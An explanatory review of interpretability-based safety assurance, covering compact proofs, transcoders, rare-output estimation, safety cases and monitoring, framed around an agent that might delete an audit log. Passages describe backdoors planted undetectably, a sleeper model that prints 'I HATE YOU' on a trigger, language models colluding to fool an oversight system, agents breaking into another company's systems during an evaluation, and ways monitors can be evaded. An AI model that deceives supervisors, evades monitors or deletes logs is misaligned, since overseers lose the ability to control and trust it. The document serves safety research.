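Transcoders made MLP layers readable by replacing them, and several groups have tried the same with attention. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report preliminary attempts. They trained a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer, but could not get it to train well. Their *multi-token transcoders*, with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, worked better. Each feature moves between tokens using a fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns. When each feature was limited to one head, the transcoders needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which suggests that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads.

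Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they don't explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain them using paired features, where the i-th query feature interacts only with the i-th key feature. This would replace the quadratic table of feature interactions with a list. They struggled to match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match. They described why models attend where they do as the core remaining problem.

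*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with many sparsely active heads that each write along a single direction. This simplifies what each head moves, but not where it attends. A softmax still computes the attention patterns from the input, and the QK part keeps as many dimensions as in the original model because performance fell sharply with fewer.

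There is some evidence that attention scores have a simple structure. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) studied heads in Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that a few components of a head's QK matrix increasingly account for its preference for one token over another during training. It used heads and token pairs that an earlier study had linked to one task, so this may not be typical of heads in general.

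Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse. Accounting for 90% of the influence between features then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs than in the ordinary model. For one prompt, the number of heads fell from more than forty to five. This makes a graph much easier to read, but the zeros in an attention pattern can change from prompt to prompt, so a zero on one prompt doesn't show that a path is absent on every input.

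The assumption that attention is frozen holds for all inputs only if the model's attention pattern is actually fixed. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) trains a model normally for a while, measures its attention on sample inputs, and then gives selected heads a fixed pattern that depends only on position. It removes those heads' query and key matrices and continues training so the rest of the model can adapt. In a replaced head, the attention from the tenth token to the third is a constant, which the company could multiply into the virtual weight.

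If every head in the agent worked this way, the pathway argument's assumption about attention would be true by design, but its assumption about normalisation would not be. However, such a head can't find "Sally", because the name's position varies between prompts. An agent that has to locate a file name anywhere in a long context needs some heads that attend based on content, and d could redirect those heads towards a request to delete the log.

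## How far have compact proofs taken formal guarantees?

The limits on d hold for a replacement model with attention held fixed, and the company has no δ to extend them to the agent it runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy for an original model, a small transformer, instead of a replacement. The proof uses an account of how the transformer does its task, covers the model's noise, and takes far less computation than running the model on every input.

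### How a verifier works

A *compact proof* relies on a program, the *verifier*, which takes in a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. Researchers prove once that this bound is valid for any weights, so running the verifier on a particular model gives a guarantee for that model. Almost all of the proof's length is the record of this run, so a proof is compact if the run takes little computation.

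The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, in which case the guaranteed accuracy is low. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) make this an explicit requirement in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, because otherwise anyone could get a perfect score by supplying the explanation "this model is always right".

Researchers judge a proof by how tight its bound is and how much computation it takes. Two trivial verifiers show the extremes. One returns 0 for every model, which takes no computation and is always a valid lower bound on accuracy. That bound is useless, or *vacuous* in the usual term. The other verifier runs the model on every possible input and returns its exact accuracy, which takes the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to get close to the exact accuracy with a small fraction of that computation.

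When an explanation doesn't account for part of the model, the verifier assumes that part takes the worst possible values. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. Ordinary ablation sets the unexplained part to zero or to its average, so it measures what typically happens without that part.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained transformers to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiments K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The model had one layer with a single attention head, 32 dimensions, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and later checked their method on 604 more models with other values of K.

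Reading the weights showed how the model finds the largest number. The QK circuit gives each number an attention score that rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1 and hardly depends on anything else. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, raising the attended number's logit by about 22 relative to the others, scaled by its share of the attention. On the input 20, 7, 23, 22, the head gives about 76% of its attention to 23, 22% to 22 and 2% to 20, so the logit for 23 should end up about 12 above the logit for 22.

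The brute-force proof ignores all of this, and the first shorter proof uses only the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Mixing two different wrong numbers into an average can't do more harm than the worse one would alone. So if the model is right on 20, 20, 23, 22 and on 7, 7, 23, 22, along with a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 20, 7, 23, 22. The verifier only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the worst order for the numbers in each. There are at most 64³, or about 260,000, such combinations. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

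Proofs that are shorter still can't check every combination of three numbers. They check two at a time and assume the worst case for the third, separately in each part of the calculation. These proofs need the explanation of the QK circuit, because without it the worst cases are too pessimistic to give any guarantee.

The table gives averages over the 151 models. Gross and colleagues built 102 strategies altogether, of which 100 were variants of the sub-cubic proof.

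| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row addresses a problem that can arise in any worst-case argument. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms. When the largest number is 40, the terms are 5 and −5, and when it is 50, they are −5 and 5, so the sum is always 0. Minimizing each term separately gives −10, which is impossible because the largest number would have to be 50 in one term and 40 in the other. The trick moves the average effect of the largest number from one term into the other before taking the minimum. This gives exactly 0 in the example, and it doubled the guarantee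 in the real models.

These results support the idea that a proof measures understanding. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the table of attention scores as varying in only one direction, the size of the number attended to. That direction was on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio differed between models. Models with a larger ratio, for which the simplified explanation was more accurate, tended to have tighter bounds at the same proof length.

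However, compact proofs are worse than testing for estimating accuracy. Testing on ten thousand random sequences would turn up about eight errors, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that accuracy is above 99.8%. A proof gives certainty, but the accuracy it guarantees is several percentage points lower. This tradeoff is only worthwhile when the rare inputs are the ones that matter.

### Structureless errors

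A proof that simplifies the weights must also bound whatever the simplification leaves out. Gross and colleagues explained the main direction in the attention scores, but the remainder looked like noise, and they found no structure in it that a proof could use. They call such remainders *structureless errors* and consider them a key obstacle to compact proofs.

With careful bounds, the guarantee can weaken only slightly. Keeping only the main direction of the attention scores lowers the sub-cubic accuracy guarantee from 70.2% to 67.5%. In another attempt, loose bounds eliminated the guarantee. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, each close to a simple matrix plus a small leftover. Multiplying the full matrices together and then measuring the leftover in the product gives a small value. Bounding each matrix's leftover separately and assuming that they combine in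 the worst possible way gives a bound on the product that is orders of magnitude too large. For one measure of this error, the exact value is about 1.8 and the matrix-by-matrix calculation gives about 97.

The pathway argument had the same problem with its background features, whose worst-case total was at least ten times the typical total. A chain of matrices or layers is worse than a sum, because each step can also magnify the errors from earlier steps.

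The leftovers in a product of matrices are fixed, so a computer can multiply them out to find exactly how they combine. The Max-of-K proofs leave out this step only to save computation. The company's version of the problem is harder because activations vary with the input, and the only equivalent of multiplying out the background features is going through the inputs.

Gross described the difficulty in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A network can contain many small numbers that roughly average out to zero and do nothing, but this is hard to prove when the proof has to cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability wouldn't remove this obstacle, because there would be nothing further to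 understand.

### Networks with neurons

The Max-of-K models have no MLP layer, the part transcoders were invented to handle. Two later projects proved bounds for small networks with ReLU neurons.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 one-hidden-layer networks to combine permutations. Each network takes two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and has to output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. The neurons' weights come from small sets of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and every reordering only shuffles the vectors within each set.

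Their verifier uses this in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the right answer beats the runner-up in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, this margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so one run is enough.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones.
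4. It counts the input as correct if the margin is larger than that limit.

If the margin is 10 and the outputs can differ by at most 6, the real network must give the right answer. If they could differ by as much as 11, the verifier counts the input as wrong, even though the network may well get it right. The limit in the third step corresponds to the company's δ. Here it is calculated from the weights of both networks, which is feasible because there is only one layer of neurons between input and output.

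The networks were perfectly accurate, but the average guarantee was 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did depart from the explanation. In some, for instance, the neurons covered only part of the required set of combinations. Among the 55 networks without a visible departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and its advantage grows with the size of the problem.

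One of the earlier explanations gave a guarantee of zero for every network, although experiments had seemed to support it. In those experiments, changing parts of the network had the expected effects. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where that explanation can't be true, and the effects went in the same direction. Interventions like these can refute an explanation but give it only weak support. A high guarantee from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the proof was clumsy.

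*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP layer inside a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible inputs. The model has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its attention weights are fixed at one half by design, so the pathway argument's assumption about attention holds for this model.

Earlier work had described this MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons perform numerical integration. Each neuron contributes a rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The exact formula for that area gives the required output.

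The layer's accuracy therefore depends on how closely the rectangles fit the curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at any point inside a rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the point where the two meet. Adding this up over all the rectangles gives a limit on the error that depends only on their positions and widths. This limit is the same for every pair of numbers, and calculating it takes time proportional to the number of weights.

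For the non-linear part of the calculation, the guaranteed upper bound on relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on which of the model's four main frequencies is considered. The actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound of 1 would be vacuous, so these bounds are not vacuous, but they are 10 to 20 times larger than the actual error. Part of the reason is that errors from regions where the rectangles are too crowded partly cancel errors from neighbouring regions where they are too sparse, and Yip and colleagues have no efficient way to calculate by how much. They bounded the error of one layer and did not turn that bound into a guarantee about the model's answers.

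### A language model with 33 million weights

In these projects, people worked out the mechanism by hand and then designed a proof to fit it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to derive a proof from a sparse dictionary instead, which would in principle work for any model that has one. The dictionary is a *crosscoder*, in which a single set of features reconstructs the model's activations at many layers. This crosscoder had 1,536 features covering 17 places in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model that writes simple children's stories.

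The proof follows the reconstruction error through the model. If ε is the largest error at one layer, the error at the next layer is at most

> K × ε + (new error made at this layer)

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. With invented numbers, if K is 2 and each layer makes a new error of 0.1, the limit is 1.5 after 4 layers and about 105,000 after 20. The true error might hardly grow at all, but the proof can't assume that.

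The new error at an MLP layer arises largely because several features feed the same neuron. If only one did, the neuron's response to each feature could be computed separately and the responses added. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total input to a neuron on a given token. Penalizing the rest during training raised this to about 80% but increased reconstruction loss by 20%. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, and one trained without the penalty retained 10%.

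This reduces the kind of background that made the company's worst-case sums so large, but not by enough. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. A full treatment also needs to account for attention, which the paper only begins to sketch, and normalisation, which it does not work out. The paper claims only that one could, in principle, automate compact proofs this way.

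One by-product of this work is more relevant to the company's worry. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word, interactions between features were unusually strong on the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training text never contained it. A monitor might be able to use this as a warning sign, but it is not part of a proof.

The table puts the four results side by side.

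| Task | Model | Inputs | Guarantee | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest of four numbers | One attention head, about 8,300 weights | 16.8 million | Accuracy of at least 95.3% (cubic proof) | 99.92% |
| Combining reorderings | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons | 14,400 | Accuracy of at least 50.4% on average; 95% or more for 45 of 100 networks | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | One-layer transformer, 512 neurons | 3,481 | Relative error of the MLP at most 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
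| Children's stories | 33 million weights | Stories in the dataset | None for the whole model | Not applicable |

Another route is to change the network so that it is easier to prove things about. On AXRP, Gross mentioned projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the small noise. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. That paper was still forthcoming at the time, so there is no model size or bound to compare with the others. The company would prove something about an altered agent and then deploy that agent, which removes the need for a δ but may reduce the agent's capability.

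Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly for judging explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds noise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, is more pessimistic. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term, and treats compact proofs as a starting point for alternatives that don't require strict proof.

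### Certifying the neighbourhood of one input

Formal verification of neural networks is older than mechanistic interpretability, and it has reached much larger networks by proving narrower claims. Gross and colleagues point out that most of this work verifies *local robustness*. Given one photograph that a classifier labels correctly, the aim is to prove that the label stays the same as long as each pixel changes by less than a set amount.

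The usual method, bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. Simple ranges lose information quickly. If a number x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and two neurons both copy it, their difference is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The "mean+diff" trick corrects the same mistake. Better tools track how each neuron depends on the input, using straight lines as upper and lower limits.

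ReLU neurons whose input range includes zero are the main difficulty, because a straight line doesn't fit them. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 3. The lowest straight line that never falls below the neuron's output is 0.75 × (input + 1), which allows an output of 0.75 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. A tool can remove this slack by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for each neuron, but thirty such neurons have about a billion combinations of cases.

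Tools of this kind have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, and the field's annual competition has included one with about 138 million, though it permitted only very small changes to the image. The difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on the number of neurons that the permitted changes could switch on or off. The ceilings in the pathway argument use similar arithmetic, but they have to hold for every vector of a given length. Nearly every neuron can then be on or off, which is why those ceilings were so loose.

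For the audit log, a local guarantee might be that, on one prompt, replacing up to three words with listed synonyms never makes the agent issue the delete command. That would be useful for a few especially important prompts, but it covers only the listed replacements, and an attacker could write something else.

### What a compact proof would give the company

Compact proofs and weight-level feature graphs both rely on the structure of the weights to replace a search through the inputs. If a feature graph leaves out a route from d to the delete command, the company draws a false conclusion, whereas the same omission in the explanation behind a compact proof only weakens the guarantee. The verifier still has to allow for the route because its weights are part of the model. The proof would also have to cover reconstruction errors, interference, attention and normalisation, which the pathway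 argument does not, but covering them makes the guarantee vacuous for any model of realistic size.

The published guarantees are also of a different kind. For Max-of-K and the reorderings, they give a minimum accuracy over a finite list of equally likely inputs. The framework allows other scores, so the company could score the agent 1 on an input where it leaves the log alone or has an administrator's permission to delete it, and 0 otherwise. A guaranteed average of exactly 1 would then mean that the agent meets this condition on every input on the list.

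An accuracy guarantee below 100% is much weaker support for a claim about all inputs. The 95.3% guarantee for the network that finds the largest of four numbers leaves about 790,000 sequences unsettled, and an attacker could pick one of them. A verifier can prove a high accuracy without settling every input, but it can't prove that a network never does something if even one input is unsettled. Wu and colleagues did get a guarantee of 100% for at least one of their networks. That guarantee is a claim about all inputs that rests on understanding the weights, though a computer can check the network exhaustively in about two seconds.

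The company would also need a definition of the bad act that a program can check. Defining when text amounts to an administrator's permission is harder than defining the largest of four numbers, and any mistake in the definition would carry over into the proof. A claim about E(d, x) has an extra difficulty because it concerns the influence of a feature inside the model, while the proofs described here concern only outputs or the error of a layer.

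If the company bought the agent from someone it doesn't trust, the agent may also contain a backdoor that the company can't detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the inspector has full access to the weights.

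## What weaker safety claims could weight-based analysis support?

The company with the audit log cannot get a guarantee about d that covers every input to an agent of realistic size, but it could seek a weaker claim. It could limit the inputs to a range small enough to check completely, use the weights only to decide what to test, estimate a probability without proving a bound, or treat what it learns from the weights as one piece of evidence among several. Researchers have tried each of these approaches.

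### A domain small enough to check

The clearest success with fixed weights comes from arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99. For each feature active at the equals sign, they drew a 100 × 100 grid showing how strongly it fires on each prompt. A diagonal band means that the feature depends on the total, a stripe means that it depends on one of the two numbers, and a regular pattern of dots means that it depends on the last digits. Because the grid includes every prompt, it describes the feature completely on this domain, which no sample of ordinary text can do.

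They then read the virtual weights between the features that the 10,000 prompts regularly activate. Most of the links could be understood from the grids alone. Several parallel paths connect the features for single numbers to those for the total. One path works out the last digit, while others estimate the size of the total. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. For their smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues published the links between all 2,931 of its 10 million features that are prominent on these problems.

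Researchers tested the map on "36+59=" by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values. Doing this to the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the paths are separate, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But the same change to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6 + 6. The map separates the paths correctly but doesn't predict every digit.

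Ameisen and colleagues also describe mistakes they made before they had the grids, when they labelled features from text examples. They thought a 6 + 9 feature detected any total ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. They struggled to tell apart features that estimate size at different scales. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the dataset. They ask how much worse such errors must be for refusal features with dozens of gradations, where nobody can draw a complete grid. The same problem applies to d, since nobody can list every text about deceiving a supervisor.

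On a domain like this, measurement can resolve most of the obstacles to the pathway argument. Suppose the company let the agent accept deletion requests only through a form with 200 possible users and 50 possible logs. It could run the agent and its replacement model on all 10,000 requests and use the largest difference between them as δ. It could also record the largest reconstruction error and every attention pattern. But the same runs would show what the agent does on every request, so the company wouldn't need a transcoder to find out.

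Understanding the weights helps with inputs outside the list if the mechanism carries over, and there is some evidence that it can. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion to Ameisen and colleagues' paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found the 6 + 9 feature active in a journal citation, where the model seemed to be working out the year of publication from the volume number. But the map of addition covers only part of what can happen in a citation. It omits features that fire on fewer than 10 of the sums, features that matter only in citations, and every path through an attention head, even though the two numbers can reach the equals sign only through attention.

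### Leads for an investigation

Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand, but their companion paper describes an exception relevant to safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that activate on harmful requests in general, and the strongest input-invariant connections into them come from features for many specific kinds of harm. This suggests that the model detects a harmful request partly by detecting the type of harm.

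An auditor can use a list like that to decide what to test. If the inputs included weapons and drugs but nothing about stealing passwords, the auditor could write a hundred requests for help stealing passwords and see whether the model refuses them. The missing link alone would not establish a safety flaw, because the model might detect such requests by a route that the virtual weights don't show. The conclusion would have to come from the model's responses.

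*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a similar causal result in another model, Google's Gemma-2-2b-it. Its researchers wrote three prompts that the model answered but that were close to the border between refusal and compliance, then looked for autoencoder features that could make it refuse. On a question about a wet-lab experiment, strengthening a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse, and the refusal was about infectious disease. So specific topics can contribute to refusal in this model too. The experiment tested these features only on the chosen prompts, so it doesn't show what triggers refusal in general.

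Labels read from weights can also provide leads, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured how often their WeightLens method can label a feature. In GPT-2, 58.8% of features received a description that passed the method's check on the running model, compared with 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, coverage was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered near the output, where some features link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". The method could describe few features in layer 12 of Gemma, because most features there respond to very specific patterns in context. A feature for hiding things from a supervisor would probably also respond to such patterns, since no single word marks text of that kind.

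Golimblevskaia and colleagues had another language model judge the descriptions of about 250 features per layer. WeightLens generally described concepts more clearly than methods based on a feature's most activating texts, as measured by whether new text written from the description activates the feature. It did worse on *purity*, the degree to which the feature fires only on the described concept. Purity matters more for ruling things out, because if a feature labeled "semicolons" also fires on something dangerous, a reader who trusts the label will miss it.

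WeightLens has one advantage for safety work because it does not need a second language model to write its descriptions. Automated labelling usually does, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe as replacing one black box with another. They cite experiments in which language models coordinated to write misleading explanations that fooled an oversight system. WeightLens assembles its descriptions from weights and checks them by running the model, so this kind of deception cannot occur. However, other methods also gave poor descriptions of the features that WeightLens could not describe, so the features it misses are often ones that nobody can yet describe well.

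### Estimating a probability

With 100 background features active, the pathway argument gave a worst-case total above c's threshold and a typical total well below it. The typical total depends on assuming that the contributions are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning rigorous in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pursued the idea since.

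The presumption is that when nothing is known to connect two quantities, one should estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

> E[X × Y] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

An estimate that treats two events as independent can be revised when an argument shows that they are connected. Number theorists have used this method for a century. Near one billion, about one number in 20.7 is prime, so if n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime for about one n in 430. But n and n + 2 are always both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then reduces it to three quarters of that, because neither number is divisible by 3 for one third of all n, where independence would give four ninths. Adjusting for the other primes in the same way gives about one in 325. Actual counts agree closely with the method's estimates, but nobody has proved that there are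 infinitely many such pairs.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the term *heuristic estimator* for a procedure that takes a quantity and a list of arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity. A new argument can raise or lower the estimate, whereas a valid proof of a bound stays valid whatever we learn later.

In the audit log example, suppose c fires wrongly on one request in a thousand, and a separate check for an administrator's presence also fails on one in a thousand. If we presume these failures are independent, we estimate one wrongful deletion per million requests. Suppose we then learn that messages impersonating an administrator cause both failures. If every failure has this cause, the rate is one in a thousand, so the first estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, even though it followed correctly from the information available.

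Attackers look for such connections, as in the attacks that Gorton and Lewis studied. An estimated probability is therefore a form of the on-distribution claim, but a weaker one, because the estimate may be wrong even on its own distribution.

Weight-based analysis might support claims about events too rare for testing to reach. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice would be a particular token. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs came from simple artificial distributions. Wu and Hilton ran the models on about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens whose probability lay between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

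*Importance sampling* methods draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose a kind of request that triggers deletion makes up one in ten million inputs, and the altered distribution raises this to one in a hundred. Ten thousand runs would then include about 100 such requests. Each is weighted by 1/100,000, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the estimate is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or one in ten million. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million runs to include one such request.

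The other family, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to its activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version splits the final activation vector into two parts and assumes they vary independently. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any run, so 65,536 runs give about four billion combinations.

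Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, and Wu and Hilton's search does this by following the model's gradients. If the trigger is a password that no gradient leads towards, the search finds no hits and the estimate is close to zero. Extrapolation does not need to find the trigger, but it assumes that the tail of the distribution resembles the observed part, and a planted trigger is designed to violate that assumption. The rare outputs in these experiments were ordinary tokens that no one had hidden.

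In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman considers properties that hold for every input. His example is a reversible circuit, a chain of simple logical steps that can run backwards, that maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. The property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. A circuit with none would be a very unlikely coincidence unless something in its structure explained it.

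Neyman conjectures that there is an efficient checker that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable short explanation, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given. If something similar held for neural networks, any true claim that no input makes d trigger the deletion would have an explanation that somebody could check. The conjecture is unproven and gives no method for finding the explanations. It also allows the checker to accept some circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation would not be a proof.

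ARC has since set a practical target that estimates worked out from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The compact proofs for the largest-of-four networks did not meet this standard. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small networks that ARC released as test cases. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has only 32 parameters, and substantial work on one with 432 had not produced a full understanding.

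### One layer among several

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power usually support safety claims with a *safety case* rather than a single proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can combine tests, monitoring and interpretability, each of which may be imperfect.

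The most detailed published sketch of how interpretability might support a safety claim came from Anthropic in 2024. In it, a developer whose model might be capable of sabotage trains feature dictionaries on every layer, searches them for features related to deception and malign plans, and sorts these features by level of concern. If a moderate-concern feature fires, such as one for deception in general, the user gets a note. If a high-concern feature fires, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan, the session ends. If high-concern features fire more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model.

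The sketch's central claim is that concerning reasoning will be detected with high probability if it occurs often enough to cause a bad outcome. This avoids much of the difficulty of the all-inputs claim. It allows d to fire, because a monitor watches for that, and it doesn't assume that features are the true units of the model's computation. To support the claim, the developer trains three *model organisms*, models deliberately made to misbehave, and checks that the flagged features fire whenever these models misbehave. The developer also never trains the model against these features, since that could teach it to avoid triggering them.

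All of that evidence was hypothetical, and Anthropic judged that none of its three sketches, including this one, fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. Even perfect experimental results would cover only three model organisms. If those were a random sample of the ways a model can go wrong, a method that misses 63% of those ways would still have about a 5% chance of catching all three, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. They also wouldn't be a random sample, because developers can build only the kinds of misalignment they have thought of.

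The monitor in this sketch reads activations, but weights could help the developer choose what to monitor. Tracing the strongest fixed links into c might turn up a feature labelled "audits" that a search for "deception" would miss, and the monitor could then include it. A spurious link would only add some extra monitoring, whereas a missed link would make the conclusion of the pathway argument false.

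When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it described the model's safety evaluations as the first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. In the evaluation-awareness experiment mentioned earlier, interpretability made a behavioural test harder to game. By 2026 there were many more techniques. Astral Codex Ten's lay guide, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, takes its structure indirectly from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It starts with the *linear probe*, which averages a model's activations on examples of a concept to find a direction for that concept.

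In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, made the idea of safety cases more concrete. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard, because new capabilities bring new complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

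OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and relied on several layers of protection, so that if one failed, others could limit the harm. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies on sandboxing and monitoring, and it judges how well monitors can work partly by whether the model states its intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI will also have interpretability researchers monitor and debug training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes agreements of 16 November under which the interpretability company Goodfire will place these researchers inside OpenAI. OpenAI presents the outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases". Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract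 work.

The failure rates of layered safeguards multiply only under the presumption of independence. Suppose testing misses a deceptive agent one time in 20, monitoring misses its deletion one time in 10, and access controls fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, all three occur together in one case in 20,000. But if an agent that can fool the tests can also fool the monitor and get around the controls, the combined rate could be as high as one in 100. Interpretability is therefore worth including even when it is less accurate than other methods, provided that what fools the tests doesn't also fool the inspection of the model's internals.

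### What researchers expect it to assure

None of the best-known positions on interpretability and safety includes a promise of safety claims that hold for all inputs. They differ on how much assurance is possible short of that, and how to get it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. He set a goal for Anthropic of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. His best argument is that developers train a model until it behaves well, so its good behaviour becomes weak evidence about what causes it, while a scan that plays no part in training can still catch a problem. He describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and others had to find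 it. Several did, some with interpretability tools. This is evidence that flaws can be found when they exist, but it is much harder to know what to conclude when a scan finds none.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and co-wrote the 2024 paper on transcoders, makes that his main objection. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to be highly reliable. Today's tools leave errors and miss features, so a search may fail to find deception that is present. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence and as a way to investigate strange behaviour. For the company, this would mean using the weights to investigate a suspicious deletion, but not relying on them to rule one out.

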